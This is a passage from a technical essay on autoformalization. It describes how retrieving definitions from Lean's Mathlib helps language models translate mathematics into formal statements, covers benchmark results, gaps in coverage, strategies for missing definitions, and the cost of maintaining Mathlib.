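The order of the definitions doesn't matter, so choosing them takes three or four fewer bits. ConNF has 1/180 as many objects as Mathlib, but choosing definitions from it takes only a third fewer bits, so keeping a library small does little to make the translator's job easier.

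A good search helps much more. If it always returned six objects that included all the right ones, choosing among them would take about 9 bits. On ProofNet, DRIFT's lists contained on average 1.2 of the 3.39 definitions needed. Picking those from the list takes about 3 bits. The other 2.2 have to come from the model's memory at 17.9 bits each, for a total of about 43 bits, down from 61.

This figure overstates the difficulty for any model that knows some algebra, since such a model would consider only a handful of objects for the word "prime". It better describes how much knowledge the search and the translator must supply combined. It also leaves out how the definitions fit together, which the translator still has to decide for every request.

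### BEq+, an automatic score

Most of these experiments compare the model's statement with a reference that people wrote. Comparing the text would not work, because one statement can have many correct forms. *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking* (Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) introduced a score called BEq+, which counts a translation as correct if Lean can prove the translation and the reference from each other.

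For each direction, a script assumes one statement and tries to prove the other in three ways. It first tries a one-step proof. If that fails, it matches the two conclusions and tries to derive the hypotheses of the assumed statement from those of the other. Finally, it tries to prove the conclusion of the assumed statement as an intermediate fact and use it to complete the proof.

The proof tools have to be weak. Any two true theorems imply each other, since each can be proved without the other, so a strong prover would accept every true translation of a true statement, even an unrelated one. But weak tools also make BEq+ miss many correct translations. Poiroux and colleagues tested it on 3,752 human-labelled translations, of which 1,142 were correct. BEq+ accepted 48.3% of the correct ones, and 98.0% of all the translations it accepted were correct.

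In one false negative from the DRIFT experiments, the problem defines f(x) as x + 1 and g(x) as x² + 3 and asks for f(g(2)). Claude Opus 4 wrote the two functions as local definitions inside the claim that the answer is 8. This is equivalent to the reference, but the script couldn't prove the equivalence.

BEq+ scores are therefore too low. People judged 31.0% of GPT-4o's first-try translations of ProofNet correct, while BEq+ accepted 18.5%. The score is better for comparing methods. Across 65 combinations of model and method, it correlated closely with human judgement (0.974, where 1 is perfect correlation). It also depends on the reference statements being correct. Poiroux and colleagues found mistakes in 118 of the 371 reference statements in the published Lean 4 versions of ProofNet, and corrected them for their own tests.

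### Results on an unfamiliar library

The ConNF test consists of 961 theorems from a formal proof that New Foundations, a system of set theory proposed by the philosopher W. V. Quine, is consistent. The library has its own vocabulary, which the models hardly knew. The table gives the share of first tries that BEq+ accepted:

| In the prompt besides the request | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Opus 4 | Goedel-V2-8B |
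|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5% | 8.1% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Definitions from Liu and colleagues' encoder | 15.2% | 12.9% | 18.5% | 3.6% |
| Definitions from DRIFT's encoder, searching with the whole request | 46.7% | 38.8% | – | – |
| Definitions from DRIFT's encoder, searching concept by concept | 35.9% | 29.3% | – | – |
| The same, with example theorems (full DRIFT) | 54.8% | 46.7% | 60.4% | 4.3% |
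| The reference's own definitions | 48.3% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 4.4% |

Access to the library accounted for most of the three large models' improvement from near-total failure to success on about half of the theorems. All three also did better with DRIFT's imperfect list and a few examples than with the exact definitions and no examples.

One request is to state that each near-litter, a kind of set in this theory, has the same size as a certain collection κ. Given only the reference's definitions, Claude Opus 4 wrote that the collection of *all* near-litters has that size. Lean accepted this, although it is a different claim from the one requested. When the prompt included a theorem that DRIFT's search had found about the size of a single, similar set, the model wrote a statement about each near-litter individually. The definitions in both prompts had the same meaning, but the theorem gave the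 model an example of how the library uses them.

The benefit of splitting the request is less clear. When the model had no example theorems, searching with the whole request gave better translations than searching concept by concept, although it found fewer of the right definitions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one search returns closely related objects, while several searches return a more varied list that confuses a model without examples. The comparison leaves out a whole-request search with example theorems, so it doesn't show whether splitting helped.

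The requests in ConNF are also easier than a mathematician's would be, because a language model wrote them from the formal statements and many contain Lean names. One names the function `ConNF.Pretangle.ofCoe` and asks for the theorem that it never sends two different inputs to the same output, which gives away much of the answer. For this request, the search found a theorem that the same is true of a companion function, so the translator had little to do beyond changing the name and the type. The requests also contain mistakes. Several expand "ConNF" as "Constructive Ordinal Notation", when it refers to the consistency of New Foundations.

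On ProofNet, where the models had seen Mathlib in training, the gains were smaller. GPT-4.1 rose from 9.4% to 17.4% on the first try and DeepSeek-V3.1 from 15.5% to 18.2%. DeepSeek did slightly better, at 19.8%, when its prompt contained only the list of concepts and no library text. With ten tries per exercise, it reached 20.3% without the library and 20.6% with it. The library helped DeepSeek little because the model already knew most of this part of Mathlib.

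### What small models gain

Goedel-V2-8B, the model in the last column of the DRIFT table, gained little from being given definitions. It got 22 of the 961 theorems right with no library, 41 with DRIFT and 42 with the reference definitions. The small gain probably has more to do with the model's training than with its size of 8 billion parameters. Its developers trained it specifically to produce valid Lean, which left it unable to follow the instructions for splitting a request, so GPT-4.1 had to do that step. On ProofNet its first-try score was 9.1% both with no library and with the reference definitions, which suggests that it makes little use of definitions in its prompt.

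Without the library, Lean accepted at least one of the model's ten attempts for 71% of the ConNF theorems, but BEq+ matched an attempt for only 11%. With DRIFT, these figures were 41% and 19%, so the share of theorems for which something compiled but nothing matched fell from 60% to 22%. Some of the unmatched attempts are correct translations that BEq+ missed, but the library seems to have turned many misformalisations into visible errors, which are much less dangerous.

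Liu and colleagues' own translator, RAutoformalizer, is a better test of what a small model can do. They started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained three versions of it, each with a different kind of help in its prompts:

| Definitions supplied | ProofNet, within 8 tries | ConNF, first try | ConNF, within 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% |
| First five search results | 18.2% | 11.5% | 16.9% |
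| The reference's own | 31.3% | 44.9% | 55.4% |

With a perfect list, a small model trained to use such lists got 44.9% on the first try, close to GPT-4.1's 48.3%. The two scores aren't quite comparable because Liu and colleagues used BEq, the forerunner of BEq+. BEq uses a language model to search for the proofs and recognised 73% of the correct translations in its own test, so it is probably more generous than BEq+. A perfect list also already includes the 41 bits of choices calculated above. With a real search, the small model's score fell by about three quarters.

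Poiroux and colleagues varied both the model and the context in a single test. They took 619 statements from six research projects in Lean, with requests that mathematicians had written themselves. Instead of searching, they gave the model the part of the project's file that comes before the statement. The scores are BEq+ on the first try:

| Prompt | Llama 3 8B | Llemma 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
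| Twelve general examples | 0.4% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| The file so far, without theorems or proofs | 6.6% | 13.8% | 17.2% |
| The file so far, without proofs | 20.3% | 24.2% | 24.6% |

With only definitions and notation, GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Llama 3 8B. Adding the statements of earlier theorems tripled Llama's score and brought it close to GPT-4o's. On corrected ProofNet exercises, with no file to draw on, people judged 31.0% of GPT-4o's translations correct and only 3.3% of Llama's. These results fit the DRIFT results and suggest that a weak translator needs worked examples from the library even more than definitions.

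The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and a current large model might have a bigger lead because it could make better use of the same file. The file also helps the model a lot, since it contains statements close to the one the model has to write. Someone extending a project would realistically have such a file, but someone with a new question and no idea where in Mathlib it belongs is less likely to.

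Lean can also help a weak translator. Poiroux and colleagues had each model write 50 translations, discarded those that Lean rejected, and kept the one most similar to the rest. On the ProofNet exercises, this raised the share of Llemma 7B's translations that people judged correct from 10.9% to 29.3%, nearly the level of GPT-4o's first try. The same method raised GPT-4o to 45.1%, so the gap remained.

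### When extra definitions do harm

The 224 competition problems in the miniF2F test set use an average of 0.43 library definitions each, so nearly everything a search returns for them is irrelevant. Within ten tries, DeepSeek-V3.1 got 61 of them right with no library and 55 with DRIFT, while GPT-4.1 got 63 with no library and 65 with DRIFT. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but individual failures show how the extra text gets in the way.

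One problem is to expand (x + 3)(2x − 6). Without the library, Claude Opus 4 declared x as a real number and wrote the equation correctly. With DRIFT's results in its prompt, it wrote a capital `X`, Mathlib's usual symbol for the variable of a polynomial, without declaring it, so Lean rejected the statement. Among 672 attempts, Zhang and colleagues found 23 in which a model succeeded alone and failed with DRIFT, and Lean accepted the failed version in 12 of these. If Claude Opus 4 had used the library only when it helped, its first-try score would have been 35.3%, compared with 31.3% without DRIFT and 32.6% with it.

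The DRIFT results for Goedel-V2-8B on miniF2F are not reliable enough to use. The percentages match a test of 225 problems, one more than the set contains, and the score without a library rises from 22% on the first try to 93% within ten tries.

Wang and colleagues found a larger effect. On 200 statements of medium difficulty, the 7-billion-parameter model behind RAutoformalizer got 29.5% right within eight tries when given no definitions, 14.5% when given the first five search results, and 25.5% when given the first ten. Only about 5% of the first five results were relevant. A small model trained to use the definitions in its prompt may well use them even when they are wrong, whereas a more capable one can ignore some of them, so a weak translator depends heavily on the quality of the search.

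### Naming the definitions directly

Wang and colleagues' method, direct dependency retrieval, replaces the search with a model that reads the request and writes the names of the definitions needed to translate it. A program then deletes any name that isn't in the library. To check names quickly, the program joins all the library's names into one long text, sorts every ending of that text alphabetically, and finds a name by repeatedly halving the sorted list.

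The model was trained on more than 500,000 pairs of requests and formal statements. Fewer than 2% of the definition names it gave were invented, 83% to 91% were relevant, and it found 82% to 92% of the definitions needed. On the same statements, 2% to 9% of the first five results from Liu and colleagues' encoder were relevant, and those results included 7% to 17% of the needed definitions.

The test statements came from the same collection as the training data, which favours the new method. The rule for matching names also accepts shortened ones. A fairer test used 300 problems from a different collection, and Lean and a language model judged the results. One specialised translator, Kimina-Autoformalizer-7B, improved from 105 correct to 128, but another, Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B, improved only from 180 to 183.

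The gains also didn't follow model size in any simple way. Across five levels of difficulty, the names raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 7 to 19 percentage points, GPT-4o's by 2 to 6, and the 7-billion-parameter model's by 1 to 12.

The program checks only that the names exist, so it would have passed `Partition`, which a contributor to Formal Conjectures used for the wrong purpose. The method also moves part of the expertise back into a model's weights, because the model learned the library's names in training. When Mathlib renames a definition, the check will discard the old name, and the translator will not get the definition it needs.

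### Correcting the statement after a first attempt

A lookup before writing can't anticipate every mistake, so *MathForm* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets the system try again. A planner decides whether a request needs the library and, if so, searches for a few key concepts. A model writes the statement, Lean compiles it, and a second model judges whether it means the same as the request. If either check fails, the error goes back to the first model, which can search again, for up to three rounds.

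They tested the parts separately on three sets of algebra problems, from undergraduate exercises to research-level material. The table gives the average share of statements that both compiled and passed the judge:

| Method | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no library | 26.4% | 7.4% |
| One attempt after a search | 29.0% | 8.6% |
| Up to three rounds of correction, no library | 40.8% | 28.8% |
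| Both | 48.0% | 36.2% |

Search alone added one to three points, and correction alone added far more. But adding search to correction gave each model about seven more points. A likely reason is that an error message such as "unknown identifier" shows exactly what to look up.

For gpt-oss-120b, search alone also increased the share of statements that compiled but failed the judge, from 0.9% to 3.2%. The share is small, but Lean can't detect these errors. On 200 human-labelled examples, the judge was right 89% of the time, and about one in eight of the statements it approved was wrong.

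Pu and colleagues then used the whole system to produce 367,000 pairs of requests and formal statements, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them to translate in a single pass without looking anything up. This model produced an acceptable statement within eight tries for 72% of problems, averaged over six benchmarks. The best specialised competitor, which has four times as many parameters, did so for 68%.

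A small model can thus learn to translate well without access to a library if larger models with access to one prepare its training data. But then nobody can inspect the definitions it relies on. When Mathlib changes, the model will also keep using the old names until someone retrains it, whereas a search index only needs rebuilding.

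## Requests the library cannot express

A search can return only what the library contains. Coverage is the share of real requests in a field that the library's definitions can express. For every other request, the translator has to do more than select and combine definitions, and a weak translator may not be able to do that.

Estimating a library's coverage requires a sample of real requests from people in the field and someone who knows the library well enough to rate each request by the definitions the library lacks for it. Yuan and colleagues made such an assessment for their benchmark MathAdv, whose 321 problems come from undergraduate and graduate textbooks and from experts. They searched Mathlib's documentation and used search tools such as Loogle, but still needed experts to judge how serious each gap was. They stated 298 of the problems (93%) in Lean and set the other 23 aside until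 Mathlib grows.

One candidate problem concerns Riemannian manifolds, which are curved spaces where one can measure lengths and angles. Suppose such a space is curved at least as much as a certain standard space, and a ball in it has the same volume as a ball of the same radius in the standard space. The claim is that the ball then has the standard space's constant curvature. Stating this in Lean requires definitions of two kinds of curvature, balls, volume and the standard spaces, and Mathlib lacks many of them. It also lacks the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which the usual proof relies on. A strong solver might prove a missing theorem, but the translator cannot state the problem without the missing definitions.

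### Main theorems from a research journal

Browning and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for current research. Their dataset, AnnalsChallenge, starts from the 207 papers that the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading pure mathematics journal, published between 2020 and mid-2026. They read each paper, identified its main result and rated from 1 to 5 how hard it would be to state in Lean with Mathlib as it stood. They then stated 50 of the results by hand, starting with the easiest.

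| Rating | Papers | Share of the 207 | Stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Mathlib has every definition) | 40 | 19% | 36 |
| 2 | 37 | 18% | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 27% | 3 |
| 4 | 44 | 21% | 0 |
| 5 (the definitions would be a major research project) | 30 | 14% | 0 |

By the strict measure, Mathlib covers about a fifth of this sample, compared with 93% of the MathAdv problems. The samples differ in selection as well as difficulty, since Yuan and colleagues chose problems that would make a good test, while Browning and colleagues took every paper in the period. The ratings are the team's own estimates, and they went out of date during the project because the team added missing definitions of general interest to Mathlib.

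Coverage varies a great deal between subjects. A paper can count under several of them:

| Subject | Papers | Stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Probability | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Dynamical systems | 21 | 4 (19%) |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 (15%) |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 (11%) |
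| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Lie groups and topological groups | 16 | 0 |

These shares don't measure coverage exactly, since the team also tried to include a wide range of subjects, but their order makes sense. Theorems in combinatorics are often about finite sets or graphs, which take few definitions to describe. Browning and colleagues say that theorems in symplectic geometry, Riemannian geometry, Lie theory and several other areas are often essentially impossible to state at present.

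Coverage doesn't guarantee a faithful statement either. After mathematicians with Lean experience had reviewed all 50 files, the team had AI models audit each file three times, using Claude Fable 5, then GPT-5.6 Sol, then Claude Fable 5 again. The prompt asked them to test special cases and look for a suspiciously easy proof or disproof. They found no mathematically significant errors in 32 files. In seven, the published theorem was false as written because it lacked an assumption. The other 11, more than a fifth of the total, still contained formalisers' mistakes after expert review, although 36 of the 50 files needed nothing that Mathlib lacked. The team fixed all the errors before the release, and nobody had reported another by October 2026.

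The rating measures how hard a theorem is to state, not how hard it is to prove. Several of the statements about finite groups are elementary, but their proofs depend on the classification of finite simple groups, which takes more than ten thousand pages and which nobody has formalised. Even so, by 2 October 2026, about six weeks after the statements went online, the public leaderboard LeanEval had accepted formal proofs of 40 of the 50, including 28 of the 36 theorems rated 1 and all 11 rated 2. The submitters worked without common limits on computing power or human help, so the results are weak evidence about any one system. For this sample, the library now limits progress more than the solvers do, because 157 papers lacked a formal statement while only ten of the stated theorems lacked a proof.

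### Definitions from graduate textbooks

Rating requests by hand is slow. In *MathAtlas*, Patel, Arias and colleagues (2026) used an automatic method on a much larger sample of about 52,000 definitions, theorems, examples, exercises and proofs from 103 graduate textbooks. For each definition, a search engine for Mathlib returned ten candidates, and a language model picked the matching one, if any. The method takes little human work, but errors in either the search or the model's choice carry over into the results.

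It also measures the coverage of single definitions, but a request usually needs several. The items in MathAtlas refer to 3.69 defined objects on average. If each object had an independent 90% chance of being in the library, a request that needs four would have a 66% chance of being fully covered.

Patel and colleagues then asked models to write the definitions in Lean. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, correctly formalised 27.9% of the definitions that the search had found in Mathlib and 16.8% of those it had not. This gap doesn't measure how much a library helps, because the model did not have Mathlib to consult. Patel and colleagues note that it had probably seen Mathlib in training, which could inflate its score on the definitions there. Those definitions also tend to be more basic, because Mathlib's contributors build from the bottom up. The paper gives the best overall score on definitions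 as 16.7% in some places and 20.3% in others. Only 20.3% can be an average of 27.9% and 16.8%, and it would mean that Mathlib had roughly three in ten of the definitions.

The textbooks also show why some subjects are so far behind. Patel and colleagues linked each item to the definitions it relies on, the definitions those rely on, and so on. The longest chain averaged about 50 steps in books on Lie algebras or quantum groups, but about 6 in books on set theory and logic. On roughly 700 items with the longest chains, the best model got 2.6% right.

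These scores have a wide margin of error because another model judged the translations. That model had agreed with people on 80% of a sample of definitions and 75% of a sample of statements. The tests mostly covered open models from 2025 and small specialised translators, and stronger systems do better. But those systems use their own knowledge of mathematics to supply the missing definitions, and curation was meant to make that knowledge unnecessary.

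### Refusing the request

When the library lacks a definition, the translator can refuse the request, use the nearest existing definition, or write a new one. Refusing is the safest option. Amazon's service refuses by returning "no translations", and Yuan and colleagues did so by hand with their 23 problems. Browning and colleagues report that the software for ArXivLean, another collection of research statements, is instructed to skip any statement that needs a definition missing from Mathlib.

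Refusing requests the library cannot express makes a translator less useful, but accuracy scores don't show this. Suppose a translator gets 90% of covered requests right and refuses all uncovered requests. It would correctly translate about 84% of requests like those in MathAdv, but only about 17% of requests like the main theorems in the *Annals*. A test that leaves out uncovered requests would score it at 90% in both cases.

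Refusing also requires the translator to detect the gap in the library, which is difficult because a search like DRIFT's returns a best match for every concept, however poor. Something has to decide whether any of the results is adequate. Rejecting a correct definition causes an unnecessary refusal, and accepting a wrong one may cause a misformalisation. Yuan and colleagues left this decision to experts.

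A refusal is more useful if someone records the reason. Many refusals are due to missing definitions, and a list of these shows what to add to the library next. The ratings in AnnalsChallenge serve this purpose for research mathematics.

### Using the nearest definition

A translator that always tries to answer tends to use whatever definition looks closest. A contributor to Formal Conjectures did this with `Partition`, which was weaker than the problem required. Models make the same mistake, and Lean accepts the result as long as the types fit.

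Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Aria*, give an example from a system that translates advanced mathematics into Lean. The problem concerns number systems with two extra units, i and j, whose squares are given numbers A and B. Mathlib has a definition with a fitting name, `QuaternionAlgebra`, but it takes three numbers a, b and c, and sets i² = a + bi and j² = c. Aria supplied A, B and 1, which defines a different system, with i² = A + Bi and j² = 1. The correct choice was A, 0 and B.

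The other problem is to show that a certain group is the quaternion group, which has eight elements. Aria wrote `QuaternionGroup 1`, which in Mathlib is a cyclic group with four elements. The correct term is `QuaternionGroup 2`.

A solver might expose these two errors, because both formal statements are false. The first fails, for instance, when A is −1 and B is 2. Mathlib also had the right object in both cases, so a more careful translator could have found it. When the library lacks the object, no available definition is right, and the closest one may well give a true statement about something else.

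One remedy is to check the translation against the library's actual definitions instead of their names. Wang and colleagues tested this on Aria's translations of FATE-X, a set of 100 hard algebra problems. Lean accepted 69 of the translations, and specialists in algebra judged 52 of these correct and 17 wrong. The team then compared several automatic checkers, all using the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

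| Checker | Wrong statements approved (of 17) | Correct statements approved (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked directly | 9 | 45 |
| Comparison clause by clause | 14 | 46 |
| The same, with Mathlib's definitions in the prompt | 5 | 50 |
| The same, with a stricter pass mark | 2 | 42 |
| Translation back into English, then comparison | 1 | 7 |

Adding the definitions cut wrong approvals from 14 to 5 and slightly raised correct ones. The curated library therefore helps with checking as well as writing, because its definitions give the exact meaning of each name. But the sample had only 17 wrong statements, all from one system.

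### Letting the model write the definition

The third option is to let the translator write the missing definition itself, as Aria is designed to do. Aria first lists the concepts that a request mentions and searches Mathlib for each. A language model reads the results and either picks a match or decides that there is none. In that case, Aria works out which simpler concepts the missing one depends on and searches for those, repeating this until all the remaining concepts are in Mathlib. It then writes the missing definitions, starting with the simplest and defining each in terms of the concepts it depends on. Lean checks each definition, and Aria uses any error messages to revise it.

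One of the requests was a conjecture that, for every ring of a certain kind, there is a structure on which every "system of parameters" is a "regular sequence". In simplified form, the resulting graph looks like this:

```
the conjecture
├─ Noetherian local ring      combine two Mathlib definitions
├─ regular sequence           in Mathlib
└─ system of parameters       missing, so write it using:
   ├─ dimension of a ring     in Mathlib
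   ├─ maximal ideal           in Mathlib
   └─ primary ideal           in Mathlib
```

Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without the library, used the name `IsSystemOfParameters` as if Mathlib already defined it. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, a specialised 32-billion-parameter translator, missed both concepts. Aria wrote the missing definition in a few lines and stated the conjecture correctly.

This was one of 14 conjectures in commutative algebra on which the team compared the systems. Human checkers found only six of Aria's translations correct (42.9%), but all the other systems scored 0. Without the graph, Aria got one right, and without the search it got none. The comparison was uneven because Aria calls a language model many times per problem, while most of the other systems had a single try. However, Goedel-Formalizer-V2 had up to 128 tries and still scored 0, which suggests that repetition alone doesn't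 close a gap in the library.

A new definition has not been reviewed as a library's definitions have, and an error in it affects everything built on it. Lean's acceptance is little evidence that a definition is correct, as the flawed definitions in Formal Conjectures showed. *Beyond the Library* (Soltani Moakhar, Gholami and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Theo, that tests each new definition before using it, much as programmers test a small piece of code.

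Theo reads a research paper, finds the main theorem and lists the concepts that Mathlib lacks. For each concept, one language model writes some well-known properties, called auxiliary lemmas, that a correct definition should have. Several others each write a candidate definition, state the lemmas in Lean and try to prove them. Theo ranks the candidates by the share of lemmas proved, by a judgement of whether the definition matches the paper, and by length. If none is good enough, it produces more. It states the main theorem only after it has a good enough definition for each concept.

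The flawed definitions from earlier sections show what such lemmas can catch:

| Flawed definition | Lemma that one can still prove | Lemma that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial growth, with the bound also required at n = 0 | Finite groups have polynomial growth | The integers have polynomial growth |
| "Cyclic", with the two phrases in the wrong order | The integers are cyclic | Cyclic groups are commutative |

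The definition of polynomial growth is too strict, so an example that should satisfy it exposes the flaw. The definition of "cyclic" is too loose. Every group satisfies it, so every example passes, and the flaw appears only when a consequence that should follow from the definition does not. A good set of lemmas therefore needs both examples and consequences, and whoever chooses them must already know the concept well. A model that misunderstands a concept may write lemmas that fit its misunderstanding. A failed proof also does not necessarily mean the definition is wrong, because the lemma may just be too hard for the prover.

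Theo's other safeguard is a judge that compares each Lean text with the paper in four ways. Two of the checks compare them directly, and two first translate the Lean back into English, with a different model in each pair. A small program removes the comments from the code beforehand, because the model that wrote the code also wrote the comments, and they could mislead the judge.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues used Theo, running mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, on seven papers in theoretical computer science and mathematics, and human experts confirmed that every main statement was faithful. One paper needed 11 new definitions. Another is about placing a facility at the median of a set of points, which is not unique when the number of points is even. Theo defined "median" as a property a point can have, so the theorem covers every possible median, as the paper intends.

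These results are much better than the 2.6% on the hardest MathAtlas items, although the two are hardly comparable. Theo had a far stronger model, many attempts and experts on hand, and its developers chose the papers and left out results about algorithms. The seven papers show that the whole system can work, but not how much the lemmas contributed.

Theo's output still needs careful reading. The main theorem in the paper about medians includes the claim that a certain bound never decreases, which was only read off a graph. Theo left this claim out, so the formal theorem is weaker than the published one. Theo also treats results cited from earlier work as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Four of the seven formalisations have two or three of these axioms, and a person needs to check each one against its source, because a false axiom could let the solver prove anything. A fifth formalisation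 assumes an inequality from the paper itself, because Theo found that the published proof of it doesn't work as written.

### Requests with more than one meaning

Some requests would remain difficult even if the library had every definition, because the request doesn't determine which one applies. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often this happens in published research. Authors rely on unwritten conventions that experts in the field know. For example, a "solution" of a differential equation can mean a classical solution, which has all the derivatives that appear in the equation, or one of several kinds of weak solution, which may lack some of them.

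The choice can change the answer completely. Take a function u on the interval from −1 to 1 that is 0 at both ends and whose slope is everywhere either 1 or −1. The number of solutions depends on what counts as one:

| Meaning of "solution" | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| The slope exists at every point | None, because a smooth curve that starts and ends at the same height must be level somewhere |
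| The curve may have corners | Infinitely many, because any zigzag with the right slopes will do |
| The curve may have corners that point up, but none that point down | One, a single peak in the middle |

Specialists call the last kind a viscosity solution. The statement "This equation has exactly one solution" is therefore true under one definition and false under the other two. Even if a library contained all three definitions, the translator would still have to choose one.

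Similarly, "Fourier transform" can mean either a function given by an explicit integral or a more general object called a distribution. For the constant function 1, the integral does not converge, but the distribution exists and is concentrated at zero. If a translator uses the integral in Lean, Mathlib's convention for integrals that don't exist makes the transform 0 everywhere. The formal statement would compile, but it would not describe the transform that analysts mean.

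Missing conditions are a milder form of the problem. One theorem in AnnalsChallenge, about random polynomials, is false for polynomials of degree 2, and another needs a certain set to be nonempty. A third bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of a logarithm that is 0 in the smallest case, so the bound fails there. Theo found a missing condition in the paper about medians, where two of the bounds can fail unless a certain product is a whole number, and added that condition to the formal statement. A strong solver can help because trying the smallest cases quickly exposes a false statement, and the repair is usually obvious.

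A solver can't determine what "solution" means, because each reading gives a sensible claim that may be true. The translator can look for clues, such as which reading the proof in the paper uses, but this takes knowledge of the field. It can also ask, as Browning and colleagues did when they were unsure. They thank 12 mathematicians for answering questions about their papers.

A library makes it easier to ask users which kind of solution they mean. If it has a separate name for each kind, the translator must choose one to write the statement, and it can show the user the alternatives. Amazon's service does something similar with its "ambiguous" verdict, but only when its translations disagree.

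### Open and closed fields

A company's leave policy is a closed field, with few enough topics that one person can list nearly all the concepts employees' questions will involve. Its owner can also decide what the words mean. If an employee asks about a sabbatical and the policy has no such category, refusing is the right response. If the company later introduces sabbaticals, someone adds one value to a list, and the same small translator can handle every later question about them.

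Engineering requirements lie somewhere in between. Each project has its own names, but the same kinds of sentence recur, which is why FRETISH could express nearly all the requirements in the projects that Farrell and colleagues describe.

Many of the definitions missing from Mathlib are standard, such as those of Riemannian geometry, and people will probably add them in time. But new papers also introduce their own concepts. Browning and colleagues rarely had to write definitions of interest to only one paper, but they began with the papers whose results were easiest to state. The paper for which Theo wrote 11 definitions may be more typical of the rest. Reviewing a definition for reuse saves no work if it will appear in only one theorem.

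Translation requires general capability again when a request needs a concept that nobody has defined, or uses a word that experts understand in several ways. Someone then has to know what the concept should imply, which examples it should include and which meaning the author probably intended. A translator that only selects from Mathlib could state at most the 40 *Annals* theorems rated 1, and the errors in AnnalsChallenge suggest that it would get some of those wrong. For the other 167, a person or a capable model has to write definitions first. In a safety specification for a hospital robot, rules about stopping and speed limits are much like FRETISH requirements, but a rule against causing distress needs a definition that no existing library is likely to have.

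## What curation costs in people, time and money

Once a missing definition has been written, it still has to be maintained. Lean releases a new version every month, contributors find better designs, and someone has to make sure that each addition fits the rest. A translator that relies on a library also relies on this upkeep, because it can't use a definition that no longer compiles. Mathlib is a good case to study because its maintainers publish figures on its size, its faults and its queue of proposed changes.

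### Keeping Mathlib working

In November 2025, a member of the Lean community counted 1,927,608 lines in Mathlib's main directories, of which 1,252,077 were code and the rest comments or blank. By June 2026, the Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* listed 107,386 definitions, 220,675 theorems and 588 contributors.

Contributors constantly rename, generalise and reorganise this code. When someone renames a definition, the old name keeps working for several months, and Lean prints a warning that gives the new one. This helps a weak translator because a simple program can make the replacement, and Baanen and colleagues mention prototypes that do. After that, the old name disappears, and any statement that still uses it stops compiling.

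Some redesigns change how people have to write a statement. Mathlib used to have a single definition for a collection with an operation such as addition and an order that respects it, so that a ≤ b implies a + c ≤ b + c. It had similar combined definitions for groups and for stricter kinds of order. Their number multiplied with each new structure, and Lean had to search through them whenever it looked for a property. Yuyang Zhao split them up:

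```lean
-- before
[OrderedCommMonoid M]

-- after
[CommMonoid M] [PartialOrder M] [IsOrderedMonoid M]
```

The change cut the time for these searches by 20% and the time to compile Mathlib by 6%. But a translator now has to write three pieces instead of one. If it omits `IsOrderedMonoid`, Lean still accepts the statement, which then covers orders unrelated to the operation. Most claims about such orders are false, so a solver would probably fail to prove the statement, and someone would have to find out why.

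Compile time matters because people stop using a library that responds slowly. A server builds and times every change accepted into Mathlib, and a bot reports any measurement that moves by 5% or more. Baanen redesigned how Lean treats structure-preserving maps as functions, which reduced the computing work of building Mathlib by 19%.

Linters do much of the routine checking. Mathlib defines 26 that run as people write code, its dependencies add ten more, and another 17 inspect the finished library. Most enforce style or tidiness, which leaves reviewers free to think about content, but a few protect the meaning of statements. For example, if someone moves code to another file and leaves out the line that closes a section, the section's assumptions stay in force and can change the statements that follow. One linter checks for this mistake.

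Another reports hypotheses that a proof never uses. It should have warned about the faulty theorem on cyclic groups, whose one-line proof did not use the number of elements in the group. An unused hypothesis is often harmless, since the theorem may just be more general than its author thought. It is still an easily detected sign of a possible misformalisation, though only once a proof exists.

The biggest job was the move from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are in practice different languages. A tool produced a rough translation, and the community then corrected about a million lines in ten months, at roughly a dozen files a day. To save time, contributors left more than 5,000 notes where the result was unsatisfactory. Three people dealt with over two thirds of these in early 2025, and about 1,500 remained two years after the move.

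Programmers call such shortcuts technical debt, because they make later work harder until someone repairs them. A script counts Mathlib's known debt every week and posts the total in the community's chat. Baanen and colleagues warn that people then work on the debt it counts and neglect the rest, such as unwritten policies.

### The review queue

A maintainer has to approve every change to Mathlib. Lean already checks the proofs, so people mainly review the design, because two correct definitions of the same concept can differ greatly in how easy they are to use. In *Scaling mathlib*, Rothgang (2025) counted 28 maintainers and 49 reviewers. Reviewers can recommend a change but not merge it, and they had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged changes. Most maintainers fit this work around teaching, supervision and administration.

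In 2025 about 1,500 proposed changes to Mathlib were open, many of them waiting for their authors or for other changes. The Mathlib Initiative, a programme set up to support the library, reported that about 300 were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. In its roadmap for October 2025 to September 2026, the Initiative calls the review queue the main constraint on Mathlib's growth.

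The money comes from Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, who gave $10 million in July 2025. According to the Lean FRO's *About* page, half went to the Initiative and half to the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The Initiative planned to recruit a professional editorial team of research mathematicians. By September 2026, it wanted 90% of review rounds to get a response in under a week. It also promised in its roadmap to report response times quarterly, but it doesn't appear to have announced whether it met the target.

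Even if reviewers met the target, some proposals would wait a long time, because the target applies to each response separately. A proposal that needs eight rounds, each answered in six days, would wait 48 days for reviewers, not counting the time its author needs for revisions.

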